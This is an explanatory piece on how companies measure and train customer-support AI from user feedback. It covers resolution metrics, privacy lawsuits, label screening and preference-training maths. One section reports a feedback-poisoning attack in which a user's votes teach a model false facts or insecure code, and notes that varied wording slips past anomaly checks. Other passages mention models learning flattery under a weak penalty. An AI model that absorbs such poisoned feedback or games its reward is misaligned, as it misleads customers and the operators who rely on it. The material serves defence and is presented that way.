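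A supplier that charges per resolution has a financial interest in how it counts resolutions. In Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin*, Intercom's Lynch argues that this pricing ties the company's income to its users' success, and that users can check the resolved conversations themselves. That is an advantage over charging for every conversation. Sierra's *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents* describes a similar model, in which unresolved conversations are mostly free. But the supplier also defines what counts as a resolution, and buyers can misunderstand the definition. In May 2025, Intercom told an audience that it would not charge for a conversation if a member of staff replied after Fin. When a buyer challenged its counting in *Fin's flawed resolution assumption* (bosbeest, 2025), Intercom said that its earlier statement had been wrong. It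 does charge in such cases unless the customer has asked for further help.

In May 2026, Zendesk, a competing supplier, added "contained" resolutions to its automated resolution rate, which had included only "verified" ones. Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) defines a contained resolution as a meaningful request that the assistant handled without human involvement or follow-up. A verified resolution also has signals confirming that the outcome was complete and satisfactory, and Zendesk still charges only for these. If 45 of 100 conversations end in verified resolutions and another 25 in contained ones, the rate rises from 45% to 70% without any change in the assistant. Zendesk also relabelled up to two years of past conversations, so a buyer may see the jump only by comparing the dashboard with an old saved report.

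Verification doesn't always require feedback from the customer. Zendesk's *About automated resolutions for AI agents*, which uses the older single category, explains that a language model reads the conversation and judges whether the assistant met the request. Zendesk criticises competitors for counting a general statement about refund times as a resolution when the customer wanted the status of their own refund. A model reading the text could detect that mismatch, but not a specific promise that the company later failed to keep. Zendesk also counts each conversation separately, so a customer who tries again through another channel doesn't cancel the first resolution.

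A small audit can show how much the rules for counting resolved tickets matter. In a comment under Zendesk's *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions*, one buyer reported checking 100 tickets and finding that the software had not really resolved about 30% of them. Under Zendesk's rule for automatic emails that suggest help articles, a ticket can count as resolved if the customer opens an article and nobody replies within 72 hours. The buyer pointed out that staff can take longer than that to reply in busy periods. Slow replies from staff could therefore raise the assistant's score. This is one buyer's anecdote, but any company can repeat the check in a day or two.

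Even explicit thanks can be misleading, because customers often can't see whether the assistant did what it promised. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, tested small models on simulated airline and retail support, where the customer saw the conversation but not the company's database. A separate model read the customers' closing messages and classed 34 conversations as successes, but the assistant had failed in 20 of them. The assistants then trained on conversations selected this way, about 80% of which were failures. In one case, a customer warmly thanked an assistant that had not completed the flight cancellations they asked for.

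Some customers also say thank you because they are giving up. In a simulated shop, Kongsilp's earlier reader gave its top score to a customer who thanked the assistant for trying and left without buying anything. A newer version first checked whether the message clearly judged the result. It wrongly counted 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints as successes, down from 15.8%, but it also recognised fewer plain acceptances, 59% instead of 70%. Real customers may be less polite than simulated ones, but "Ok thanks" is still weak evidence that a refund went through. For its own use, the retailer could count a conversation as resolved only if its records show the right outcome and the customer doesn't raise the same problem again on any channel within seven days.

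### Training on follow-up messages

Follow-up messages are plentiful and often explain what was wrong, so several research groups have tried to train models on them. Jin and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter model rewrite each unsatisfactory reply using the user's next message. They paired each rewrite with the original reply and labelled the rewrite as preferred. They then used a reward model to remove low-quality pairs, including those in which the rewrite scored below the original.

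The trained model did much better, but only part of the improvement came from what users had written. Each model received a summary of the user's past preferences, and a model judge compared its replies with ChatGPT's original ones. The untrained model won 31.3% of comparisons, the model trained on user-guided rewrites won 54.9%, and a model trained on replies regenerated without the follow-up won 47.3%. On AlpacaEval, a standard set of single questions, the two training methods were almost equal, at 35.2% and 34.7%. Filtering made a larger difference, increasing the gain from training on user-guided rewrites from 2.5 points to 23.4 in the user-based comparison.

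In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found that users' follow-up messages are informative about the users but unreliable for training. They labelled every user turn in about 100 conversations and found that feedback made up more than half of the later messages. Most of it was negative, and users sometimes praised undesirable behaviour, such as a model breaking its safety rules. A small commercial model used to detect feedback automatically found only 36% of it, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

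Liu and colleagues then had a stronger model rewrite replies that had drawn complaints, using either the original request and the user's follow-up or the request alone. They trained the models Vicuna and Mistral on 20,000 conversations of each kind. The table shows the results for WildChat conversations. The two tests use different scales, and higher is better on both.

| Training data | Short questions, Vicuna | Short questions, Mistral | Long questions, Vicuna | Long questions, Mistral |
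|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Rewrites without the follow-up | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Rewrites with the follow-up | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Including the follow-up helped with short questions but hurt with long, detailed ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that the follow-up may teach a model to guess at wishes the user hasn't stated, which is useful when a request is vague but harmful when the user has already said exactly what they want.

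Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the problem lies partly in the grading. They had two models revise 1,000 real replies with and without seeing the user's complaint. With the complaint, the larger model fixed the reported problem in 89% of cases instead of 70%, and the smaller one in 53% instead of 26%. When only the revision that used the complaint fixed the reported problem, a model judge that hadn't seen the complaint preferred that revision just 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. The judge tended to reward improvements in style and miss corrections of substance.

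The figures for real conversations are approximate, because another model judged whether each problem was fixed, and its judgments agreed only weakly with those of human reviewers. Agreement was good on replies that the researchers had deliberately damaged, and complaints helped there too. Those tests also show that a comment helps much more than a thumbs-down. The smaller model fixed 49% of the damaged replies unaided, 60% when told only that something was wrong, and 81% when told how to fix it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues showed that follow-ups contain useful information, but they trained no models, so their study doesn't show whether training on follow-ups would improve answers to new customers.

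Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, did train on follow-ups, without writing new replies. For each word or word fragment *yᵢ* in the original reply, they calculated

*Aᵢ* = log π(*yᵢ* | *x*, *o*, *y*₍<ᵢ₎) − log π(*yᵢ* | *x*, *y*₍<ᵢ₎),

where *x* is the conversation so far, *o* is the user's next message and *y*₍<ᵢ₎ is the reply up to that point. If the lamp customer writes "No, it arrived broken", the words "change of mind" become less likely once the model has seen that message. *Aᵢ* is then negative, and training makes those words less likely in similar conversations. An unrelated follow-up barely changes the probabilities, so the model learns almost nothing from it.

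Training on 14,000 conversations chosen because they contained feedback raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score on AlpacaEval from 49.3% to 51.9% and slightly improved its scores on every other main test. A model half that size gained more on AlpacaEval, rising from 37.9% to 46.1%, but its score on hard mathematics and coding fell from 9.0% to 7.8%. With randomly chosen conversations, the larger model gained 1.4 points on AlpacaEval instead of 2.6.

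A follow-up can also combine messages that need different treatment. Suppose the lamp customer writes: "It arrived broken. Please keep it short. And where is my other order?" In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) split such messages into parts and ask, for each part, whether every fully correct answer to the original request would have to satisfy it. The damage is a required correction, so it changes the model's default behaviour. Brevity is an optional refinement, which a second component learns to apply only where it fits. The question about the other order is not feedback on the first reply, so the model learns nothing about that reply from it. Much real feedback needs this sorting, since only about 48% of the feedback in the conversations that Don-Yehiya and colleagues examined applied to everyone who might ask the same question.

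None of these methods checks whether the customer is right. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that users could steer a model towards unsafe behaviour through repeated interaction, and that their method cannot by itself distinguish harmful from harmless feedback. At the retailer, a customer who changed their mind on day 50 may answer a correct refusal with "That's wrong, you owe me a refund". Unless someone checks the order record, that message looks much like a complaint about a cracked lamp.

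## Screening feedback and tracing each failure to its cause

Before the retailer changes its assistant in response to the complaint about the cracked lamp, it has to find out whether it may use the conversation, whether the complaint is justified and which part of the assistant failed. These checks eliminate many records. A contract may forbid the retailer from using a conversation, a rating may be a duplicate or a mistake, and the cause of a justified complaint may remain unclear.

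### Permission to use a conversation

A company that may use a customer's message to answer it isn't automatically allowed to train a model on it. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to have a legal ground for each purpose for which it uses personal data. A supplier that handles personal data for a client may generally use it only as the client has instructed. The regulation doesn't cover anonymous data, but data is anonymous only if nobody could reasonably work out whom it describes.

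Companies therefore de-identify conversations, which means removing the details that point to a person. Direct identifiers, such as an email address or an order number, are fairly easy for software to find because they have a regular form. Indirect identifiers are harder to find because an ordinary phrase can identify someone. If the lamp customer mentions that she runs the only bakery in a named village, removing her name does little to protect her identity. De-identification can also remove details needed to understand an example. Without the delivery date, nobody can tell why the lamp qualified for a refund, so the retailer should replace the date with "twelve days after delivery" instead of just deleting it.

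All this has to happen before training, because the retailer can't easily remove what a model has learned from a conversation, even though it can quickly delete the conversation itself from a database.

*AI model training and fine-tuning* (Doyle, 2025) sets out Intercom's rules for training its own models on conversations between Fin and customers, along with details such as the date and the help articles Fin retrieved. Intercom first removes direct and indirect identifiers and any reference to the client company. It still treats the data as subject to the GDPR, which is sensible because de-identification can miss identifying details.

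Intercom automatically leaves out several groups of clients:

- clients with a business associate agreement, the contract that US law requires when a supplier handles patients' health data;
- clients whose workspace Intercom hosts in the EU or Australia;
- clients with negotiated contracts signed before September 2025, which lack the clause permitting this use;
- clients on trial accounts;
- clients that have already opted out.

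Intercom uses the conversations of all other clients unless they opt out in their settings. The exclusion for Europe depends on where Intercom hosts the data, so a German shop with a workspace hosted in the United States would have to opt out itself. Intercom processes an opt-out request within 30 days and then stops using the client's data to create new training data. The promise covers only new training data, so Intercom might not retrain models that have already learned from the client's conversations.

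Intercom also excludes every conversation between a customer and a human agent. This protects staff and customers but removes some of the best evidence. If Fin refuses the lamp refund and a human agent grants it the next day, Intercom can train on the refusal but not on the conversation that corrected it. The retailer can still use that conversation, for example to improve a help article.

Training one model on many companies' conversations creates another risk, because language models can memorise unusual passages and repeat them later. Suppose the retailer quietly refunds regular customers up to day 60, and its assistant mentions this in a few conversations. A shared model trained on those conversations might offer refunds up to day 60 to a competitor's customer. Removing the retailer's name would hide whose rule it was, but the competitor's assistant would still be offering a refund that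 the competitor never agreed to.

Separate databases and search indexes stop an assistant from looking up another client's documents, but they don't help once the information is in a shared model's weights. To keep its information out of those weights, a client has to opt out or use a model that the supplier trains for it alone. Intercom has an outside firm, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, test Fin every quarter for leaks of personal data and leaks of data between clients. Passing these tests doesn't prove that there are no leaks.

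Privacy rules affect internal assistants too. NVIDIA's policies restricted storing complete questions and answers from its employee assistant, and Shukla and colleagues report that this limited how thoroughly they could analyse its failures.

### Lawsuits over recorded calls

In the United States, callers have sued several suppliers of AI telephone software under the California Invasion of Privacy Act. One section prohibits intercepting a communication in transit, and another prohibits recording a confidential one without everyone's consent. The shop is a party to its own calls, so the dispute is mostly about whether the supplier is eavesdropping. A supplier that only records calls for the shop is not an eavesdropper, but one that also uses them to improve its own models looks more like an outsider listening in.

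Courts disagree about whether the supplier must have used the calls or only been able to use them. Goodwin (2025) reports that in February 2025 a court let a claim over Google's call-centre software proceed because Google was able to train its models on the calls, even though Google denied doing so without its business customers' consent. Duane Morris' *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant* (2025) describes a similar ruling on software that takes telephone orders for restaurants such as Domino's. In November 2025, a court ruled the same way against Invoca, whose software analyses calls to its business clients. Farley and Saladrigas (2026), in *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground*, note that the court acknowledged the split and chose the broader test, under which the ability is enough.

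A supplier's position is even weaker if it actually trains on the data. In August 2026, a court let claims proceed against Otter.ai, which records and transcribes online meetings. According to National Law Review's *INVITED PARTICIPANT OR THIRD-PARTY EAVESDROPPER?*, Otter couldn't be treated as the host's own recording tool because it allegedly kept the recordings and trained its models on them.

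These rulings let a case continue without deciding whether anyone broke the law. Other rulings have favored suppliers. In January 2026, an Illinois court dismissed a patient's federal Wiretap Act claim against RingCentral, whose software transcribed calls to dental clinics, because the act exempts what a communications provider does in the ordinary course of its business. The patient then amended her complaint to allege, among other things, that RingCentral trains its own models on patients' calls, according to Sheppard Mullin's *When AI Answers The Phone* (2026).

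In October 2026 a judge also ruled for Google, dismissing the claims over calls to Home Depot and sending people who had called Verizon, Uber and Discover to arbitration (Eslinger, 2026, *Google Avoids Wiretap Claims Over AI Customer Service Calls*). Google had argued that these businesses had told callers about outside service providers (MLex, 2026, *Google says amended US complaint in wiretap case still fails*). According to National Law Review's *GOOGLE ARBITRATION VICTORY IN CIPA LITIGATION*, the judge treated lack of consent as part of the callers' claim and not merely as a defence for Google to raise. That makes the wording of a company's privacy policy important.

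A vague recording notice may not be enough. *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) describes a suit against SoundHound, whose software answered a woman's call to a Chipotle restaurant. She was told the call "will be recorded" but alleges she was not told that an outside AI company would use it to improve its models. She relies partly on SoundHound's privacy policy, which describes such use.

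The retailer would be safer if its notice mentioned both the outside supplier and any training. The retailer should also ask whether the supplier keeps and reuses calls. If the supplier shouldn't, a technical block is better than a promise, since some courts consider what the supplier could do.

### Duplicates and mistaken labels

Some of the records the retailer is allowed to use will still mislead it. Duplicates are the easiest to remove. Shukla and colleagues assembled 761 examples to retrain one part of NVIDIA's assistant and found that 76 were duplicates. If twenty customers complain about the same wrong reply, a model trained on all their complaints gives that reply far too much weight. If copies of a question end up in both the training data and the test, the model can pass by memorizing the answer. The retailer should train on one copy but record how many there were, because twenty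 complaints about one help page are a good reason to fix that page first.

Mistaken labels, such as a complaint about a correct refusal, are harder to spot. For refunds, checking each complaint against the order record and the written policy should settle most such cases before the complaint counts as evidence of an error.

Programs that check feedback make mistakes too. At NVIDIA, a model judge checked the negative ratings for questions that the assistant had sent to the wrong source. It flagged 140, but only 32 were real errors, so 77% of the flagged cases were false alarms. Shukla and colleagues report that the judge was 77% accurate but don't show how they calculated this. If they mean the share of all 495 verdicts that were right, a judge that never flagged anything would have scored about 94%.

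The judge was still useful because it let specialists concentrate on 140 cases instead of 495. But if NVIDIA had trained on the judge's verdicts without checking them, more than three quarters of the "corrections" would have changed decisions that were already right. Automatic filters can also discard good examples, so a company that uses one, as Airbnb did, should have someone read a sample of what it removes.

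### Votes meant to mislead

Some wrong labels are deliberate. A customer who wants easier refunds, or a competitor who wants the retailer's assistant to give bad advice, could praise false replies, hoping the next version learns from them. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues at MIT and IBM (2025) tested whether a single ordinary user could do this by simulating an attacker who could only send messages and vote on the replies.

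Hillel and colleagues mainly used Zephyr, a model with 7 billion weights, and cross-checked their results on Qwen 2.5, which is about the same size. In the standard experiment, the model trained on 2,000 examples, 200 from the attacker and the rest from a public collection of ordinary preferences. They then asked the model either to choose between a correct and a false answer or to write its own.

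| What the attacker promoted | False answer chosen, before | False answer chosen, after | Free answers affected, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| An invented animal | 5% | 65% | No clear effect |
| False financial news | 34% | 81% | No clear effect |
| Insecure program code | Not given | 53% | 60% |

The model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a company that checked only general ability would have missed the attack. Adding ordinary feedback didn't weaken the attack much. In the financial news experiment, 100 malicious examples had a measurable effect, and the model still chose the false answer 73% of the time when those examples were mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones. The retailer in the earlier example receives 1,200 ratings a month, so 100 malicious votes would be a twelfth of a month's total.

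The results are more reassuring when the model writes its own answers, as a customer support assistant does. For the animal and the news, even 2,000 malicious examples out of 5,000 had no clear effect on these answers. With 5,000 out of 10,000, the false content appeared in 16% of them. Hillel and colleagues also tried training on preference pairs, which had much smaller effects of about 11% when the model chose an answer and 5% when it wrote one. The models were small, and the experiments couldn't include commercial suppliers' safeguards.

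The code result is the most worrying for a shop. Hillel and colleagues suggest that feedback can more easily make a model favour something it can already do than teach it a new fact. An assistant can already grant refunds, so malicious votes might make it grant more of them, even if they couldn't teach it a false 60-day rule.

Hillel and colleagues tested no defences, so the case for the usual ones is indirect. The finding that the number of malicious examples matters more than their share supports capping the ratings used from each customer. With a cap of three a month, an attacker would need 34 accounts to get 100 ratings used in one month. The cap has almost no downside, but it fails if people can rate without logging in or can open accounts freely.

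Anomaly checks flag unusual patterns, such as a burst of ratings from new accounts or many messages with nearly the same wording. They should catch careless attackers. However, varied wording worked at least as well as a single wording in the experiments, so attackers could easily evade a check that only compares texts.

To catch false claims, a person or program can check each praised reply against the company's documents and records before it enters the training data. The claim-checking at T-Tech shows this is feasible, but requiring records to support every claim would discard many honest replies, because company records are often incomplete. Fact checks would also miss bad habits that involve no false statement, such as refunding too readily.

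The retailer could avoid much of the problem by using votes only to decide which conversations its staff read. An employee would then assign the training label, and a malicious vote would waste a few minutes of that person's time. Reading all 1,200 rated conversations would take 60 hours a month at three minutes each.

### NVIDIA's 495 complaints

Once a company trusts a complaint, it still has to find which part of the assistant caused the problem. NVIDIA's assistant first sends each question to one of seven "experts", which cover different material such as company policies, public holidays or the café menu. It then rephrases the question for search and continues much as Fin does. The software records the results of these steps, so engineers can see where the process went wrong.

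About 800 of the 30,000 employees with access used the assistant each week, asking about 2,000 questions. In three months they left 729 positive and 495 negative ratings, or about one rating for every 21 questions.

Shukla and colleagues traced 26 of the 495 complaints (5.25%) to routing. For example, when someone asked how many vacation days NVIDIA Canada has, the assistant consulted the calendar of public holidays instead of the company's policies. The researchers attributed about 3.2% of the complaints to rephrasing. In one case, the assistant found nothing because it had expanded "RESS planning team" to "Resource Planning team", when RESS stands for Real Estate & Site Services.

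The counts are inconsistent. Elsewhere, the paper reports 32 routing errors, which would be 6.5%. The team estimated the rephrasing figure from 250 complaints they read by hand, but the 10 errors they found would be 4%, not 3.2%. Even on the higher figures, the two causes account for less than 11% of the complaints. By the published count, 453 complaints, or 91.5%, fell under "other errors".

NVIDIA repaired both steps by fine-tuning a smaller model. For routing, it combined 729 existing examples with the 32 corrections, removed duplicates and set aside 40% of the remaining examples for testing. For rephrasing, it chose four of the ten errors as patterns and used a much larger model to generate 5,000 artificial examples from them. It set aside a tenth of these for testing.

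| Step | Model | Accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | Original, 70 billion weights | 96% | 0.26 s |
| Routing | Small, 8 billion weights, untrained for the task | 14% | 0.08 s |
| Routing | Small, with a tuned prompt | 86% | 0.08 s |
| Routing | Small, fine-tuned | 96% | 0.08 s |
| Rephrasing | Original, 70 billion weights | 73.8% | 1.9 s |
| Rephrasing | Small, fine-tuned | 77.5% | 1.1 s |

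The clearest gain is that the smaller models are cheaper to run. Routing became 70% faster but no more accurate. The assistant took about 12 seconds to answer a question, so if the steps run one after another, the two repairs together saved roughly one second per question.

It is less clear how far the repairs fixed the errors behind the complaints. If NVIDIA divided the corrected routing cases evenly, only about 13 of the 274 test questions came from them, so a model could get all 13 wrong and still score 95%. The gain in rephrasing was about 18 more correct answers out of 500, on artificial questions all derived from four real ones. The assistant handled the questions about Canada and RESS correctly after the repairs, but two examples are weak evidence that the other errors were fixed.

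Even perfect repairs to routing and rephrasing would have removed only about 42 of the 495 complaints. Shukla and colleagues conclude that search, ranking and writing need further work. They could repair the first two steps because they had identified the errors there, while most of the other complaints had no specific diagnosis. The retailer should instead take a random sample of perhaps 100 justified complaints, assign a cause to each, and start by fixing the most common cause.

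### Finding the faulty part

The most reliable way to find a cause is to rerun the failed conversation with one thing changed. For the lamp, an engineer first checks whether the language model received the page on damaged goods. If it didn't, the engineer adds the page by hand and reruns the message. If the reply is now correct, the search component probably caused the failure, provided that the page was available for it to find.

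If the model already had the page, the engineer checks it for ambiguity and tries a clearer version, then removes or rewrites any instruction that might conflict with it. Each test needs several runs because a model can reply differently to the same message. If the assistant still refuses, the engineer tries twenty differently worded damage claims. One refusal may be due to a particular phrase, while twelve would suggest a fault in the model itself.

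Software can draft such a diagnosis, but the missing information may not be written down anywhere. Snowflake's *Eliminate Agent Accuracy Loss with Long-Term Cortex Memory* describes a demonstration in which an assistant answered questions about an invented shop's sales. A user asked how many orders there had been in 2025, received the answer 11,450, and commented only that the number looked too high. A language model analyzed the comment and the record of how the assistant had reached its answer. It identified test orders as a possible cause and, instead of making up a rule, generated a question about whether the count should exclude them.

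### Lessons that a person approves

In Snowflake's demonstration, the person responsible for the data answered that question and approved a short lesson to exclude internal test orders from all figures. The software stored the lesson in a searchable table. When another user asked about orders in the first half of 2026, the assistant found the lesson and gave the correct figure of 5,451 instead of 5,734, with no change to its model's weights.

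A human-approved stored lesson takes effect only after a person accepts it, unlike memory that an assistant writes for itself. The approval step protects against poisoning, since a malicious complaint can at most produce a draft. Lessons are quick to add and delete, and they take up space in the model's input only when search retrieves them as relevant.

Snowflake tested three lessons on 33 new questions, and accuracy rose from 48% to 100%. The test strongly favoured the lessons, because Snowflake had built the shop's data description without three business rules and the lessons supplied exactly those rules. With only three lessons, search was also unlikely to pick the wrong one. A company with 3,000 lessons would have to deal with some that contradict each other or stay in use after the policy has changed, so each lesson needs an owner and a review date.

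The demonstration also shows when a lesson is only a temporary fix. A rule that test orders never count applies to every sales question, so it belongs in the description of the data, where the assistant doesn't need search to find it. Lessons are better suited to narrow exceptions that matter in a few conversations.

### Choosing what to change

Suppose the retailer's assistant has again refused a refund for an item that arrived cracked less than 30 days ago. If the order system gave it the wrong delivery date, the retailer should repair that system, not the assistant. Otherwise the right change depends on what the engineer found. If changing the documents, instructions or lessons would fix the fault, the retailer should try that first, because it can make those changes within hours and reverse them easily. A company that rents its assistant may have no access to the search component or the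 weights, and would then have to report faults in them to the supplier.

| What the engineer found | What to change | Why | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The page on damaged goods is missing, outdated or unclear about the 30 days | The document | Customers and staff rely on the same page | Restore the earlier page |
| The model had the right page, but a general instruction not to refund used goods overrode it | The instruction | The conflict affects every damage claim | Restore the earlier instruction |
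| The page asks for a photo, but staff also accept a courier's damage report | A human-approved stored lesson | The exception matters in few conversations and may not last | Delete the lesson |
| The right page exists, but search missed it or ranked the change-of-mind page above it | The search component | A model given the wrong page will keep applying the wrong rule | Return to the earlier search or ranking model |
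| The model had the right page and clear instructions but still refuses many differently worded damage claims | The model's weights | The error is widespread, and clearer input hasn't fixed it | Return to the earlier model, which also loses the update's other improvements |

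## Training the model on feedback

The model wrongly refused twelve of the retailer's twenty damage claims. Once the retailer has traced those refusals to the model's weights, the choice of training method depends mainly on the form of the feedback.

| What the company has | Suitable method | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that people approved or corrected | Supervised fine-tuning | Makes those replies more likely |
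| Two replies to one message, one marked as better | Direct preference optimization (DPO) | Raises the better reply relative to the worse one |
| Single replies marked good or bad | Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) | Raises good replies and lowers bad ones |
| A way to score any new reply | Reinforcement learning | Makes high-scoring replies more likely |

Developers often combine these methods. According to Interconnects, a newsletter on AI training, developers in 2022–2023 usually fine-tuned a model, then trained a reward model, then applied reinforcement learning. Open recipes also included DPO from 2024, and large-scale reinforcement learning became central in 2025.

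### Imitating approved replies

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to predict an approved reply one word or word fragment at a time. Training reduces the loss

*L* = −Σᵢ log π(*yᵢ* | *x*, *y*₍<ᵢ₎),

where *x* is the input, *yᵢ* is the next fragment of the approved reply, *y*₍<ᵢ₎ is the reply up to that point, and π is the probability the model gives to that fragment. If the model gives "refunded" a probability of 0.1 where the approved reply has that word, the word adds 2.30 to the loss. At a probability of 0.9 it adds only 0.11.

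The model also copies mistakes, such as the false promise of 24 hours in the edited lamp reply, and it gets no examples of what to avoid.

A company that has too few approved replies can produce more by rejection sampling. The model writes several replies to each message, a person or a model judge scores them, and the company trains only on the best. If the retailer's assistant has a 40% chance of handling a damage claim correctly, four attempts will include at least one correct reply 87% of the time. However, messages on which every attempt fails add nothing to the training data, so it can fill up with easy cases. *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue* (Gao, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes OlaMind, a customer service model that ByteDance trained with repeated rejection sampling.

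### Learning from preference pairs

A preference pair doesn't show how good either reply was. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that each reply has a hidden score, or reward, *R*, and that only the difference between two rewards matters. The probability that a person prefers reply *y*⁺ to reply *y*⁻ is then

P(*y*⁺ over *y*⁻) = exp *R*(*x*, *y*⁺) / [exp *R*(*x*, *y*⁺) + exp *R*(*x*, *y*⁻)] = σ(*R*(*x*, *y*⁺) − *R*(*x*, *y*⁻)),

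where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and rewards of 2 and 1 give 73%. To train a reward model, developers adjust its scores to minimise −log P over all the pairs they have collected.

Pursuing the highest reward alone would be risky, because a reward model is accurate only for replies like those it learned from. Developers therefore maximise

average *R*(*x*, *y*) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

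Here π is the model in training and π_ref is the reference model. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log[π(*y* | *x*)/π_ref(*y* | *x*)] over the replies π generates, so it grows as π moves away from π_ref. β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away. The penalty also helps keep the model from giving nearly the same reply every time.

The best possible solution has a simple form:

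π\*(*y* | *x*) = π_ref(*y* | *x*) exp(*R*(*x*, *y*)/β) / *Z*(*x*).

A reply's new probability is proportional to its reference probability times exp(reward/β), and *Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the reference model refuses the lamp refund 80% of the time and grants it 20% of the time, and the reward is 0 for refusing and 1 for granting. The optimal model grants the refund 40% of the time with β = 1, 65% with β = 0.5, and 99.98% with β = 0.1. A small β would also make a wrongly rewarded reply almost certain. A reply that the reference model would never write keeps a probability of zero, however high its reward.

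Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used this formula to do without a separate reward model. They rearranged it to express the reward through the two models' probabilities:

*R*(*x*, *y*) = β log[π\*(*y* | *x*)/π_ref(*y* | *x*)] + β log *Z*(*x*).

The last term is the same for every reply to a message, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry model subtracts one reward from another. That leaves the DPO loss,

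*L* = −log σ(β*r*(*y*⁺) − β*r*(*y*⁻)), with *r*(*y*) = log[π(*y* | *x*)/π_ref(*y* | *x*)].

This is the same calculation that compared the human agent's edited lamp reply with the original draft.

Suppose β is 0.1, and partway through training the log-ratio *r* is +2 for the preferred reply and −1 for the other. The model is then about 7.4 times as likely as the reference model to produce the preferred reply, and about 0.37 times as likely to produce the other.

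1. The margin is 0.1 × 2 − 0.1 × (−1) = 0.3.
2. The probability of the recorded preference is σ(0.3) = 0.574.
3. The loss is −log 0.574, or about 0.55.

Before training, both log-ratios were 0, the probability was 0.5 and the loss was 0.69. Training gives the most weight to pairs that the model still ranks wrongly, and this pair's weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.426. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could make a model's output degenerate.

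DPO's loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so it can improve even when the preferred reply becomes less likely. Log-ratios of −1 and −4, for example, also give a margin of 0.3. The lost probability goes to other replies, which perhaps nobody has judged. This may help explain why, in the simulations by Misra and colleagues, training on pairs alone made summaries worse, while adding the edited text as a target made them much better. Another method, ORPO, similarly combines imitating the preferred reply with lowering the odds of the rejected one, and it needs no reference model.

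### Learning from single ratings

Customers usually rate one reply, so their thumbs don't form pairs. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, adapted a theory by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. KTO gives each rated reply a value:

- for a good reply, *v* = λ_D σ(β(*r*(*y*) − *z*₀));
- for a bad reply, *v* = λ_U σ(β(*z*₀ − *r*(*y*))).

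The loss is λ_D − *v* for a good reply and λ_U − *v* for a bad one. As in DPO, *r* is the log-ratio and β controls how quickly the effect levels off. The reference point *z*₀ is an estimate of how far the model has moved from the reference model overall. The weights λ_D and λ_U set how heavily good and bad examples count.

If a good reply has a log-ratio of +2, β is 0.1, *z*₀ is 0.5 and both weights are 1, the reply's value is σ(0.15) = 0.537 and its loss is 0.463. Training can reduce that loss by making the reply more likely than the model's general shift would.

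The retailer had 480 positive and 720 negative ratings in a month. Setting λ_D to 1.5 and λ_U to 1 would give the two groups equal total weight, but it wouldn't make the raters representative or fix a thumbs-down given to a refusal that followed the policy.

In tests on models with 1 billion to 30 billion weights, Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO matched or beat DPO, and could match it with up to 90% fewer good examples. Many of their single ratings came from splitting preference pairs, and these are probably less noisy than customers' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They also found that the preference methods they first compared added almost nothing to supervised fine-tuning for models with up to 7 billion weights. Those models are now old, but a company should still measure what supervised fine-tuning achieves alone before adding a second stage.

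### Scoring new replies during training

In reinforcement learning, the score for each new reply can come from a reward model, a model judge or a direct check, such as whether the assistant issued a refund for an eligible order.

Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO) compares several replies to the same message. Each reply's score becomes

*Aᵢ* = (*Rᵢ* − group mean) / group standard deviation.

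Suppose the assistant writes four replies about the cracked lamp. The first and fourth grant the refund and score 1, while the second and third refuse it and score 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so subtracting the mean from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives +1, −1, −1 and +1. Training then makes every fragment of the first and fourth replies more likely and those of the other two less likely, within limits on how far one step can go. If only the first reply had scored 1, it would have received +1.73 and the others −0.58 each, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly.

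If all four replies earn the same reward, every result is set to zero and the model learns nothing from the message. If an assistant succeeds at a task once in a hundred attempts, 85% of groups of 16 attempts would contain no successes. For such a task, the company would first need good examples for fine-tuning.

OlaMind's training used 16 replies per message. In *How to Train a Real-World Silicon Concierge?*, Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026) used groups of eight replies to train OneModel, which serves merchants at the payments company Ant International. Fin also lists GRPO among its training methods.

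Both teams used a weak penalty for moving away from the reference model. Ant International used a β of 0.001, and ByteDance used 0.0001 in its first round of reinforcement learning and 0.001 in its second. These numbers aren't directly comparable with the 0.1 in the DPO example, because the effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards. A weak penalty lets the model learn more from the reward, but makes it easier for the model to pick up flattery and other habits that happen to score well.

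### Feedback on an older version

Feedback becomes less useful when the model changes. Suppose the retailer's January version refused refunds for cracked items, while its March version grants them but promises the money sooner than it will arrive. Training the March version on complaints about the January version would discourage refusals it no longer writes, and might make it grant refunds too readily, without correcting its promises about timing.

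The retailer can still give the customers' January messages to the March version, have people or a model judge assess the new replies, and train on those judgements. Rafailov and colleagues recommend drawing the pairs for DPO from the reference model. When the pairs come from another source, the researchers first fine-tune the reference model on the preferred replies to reduce the mismatch.

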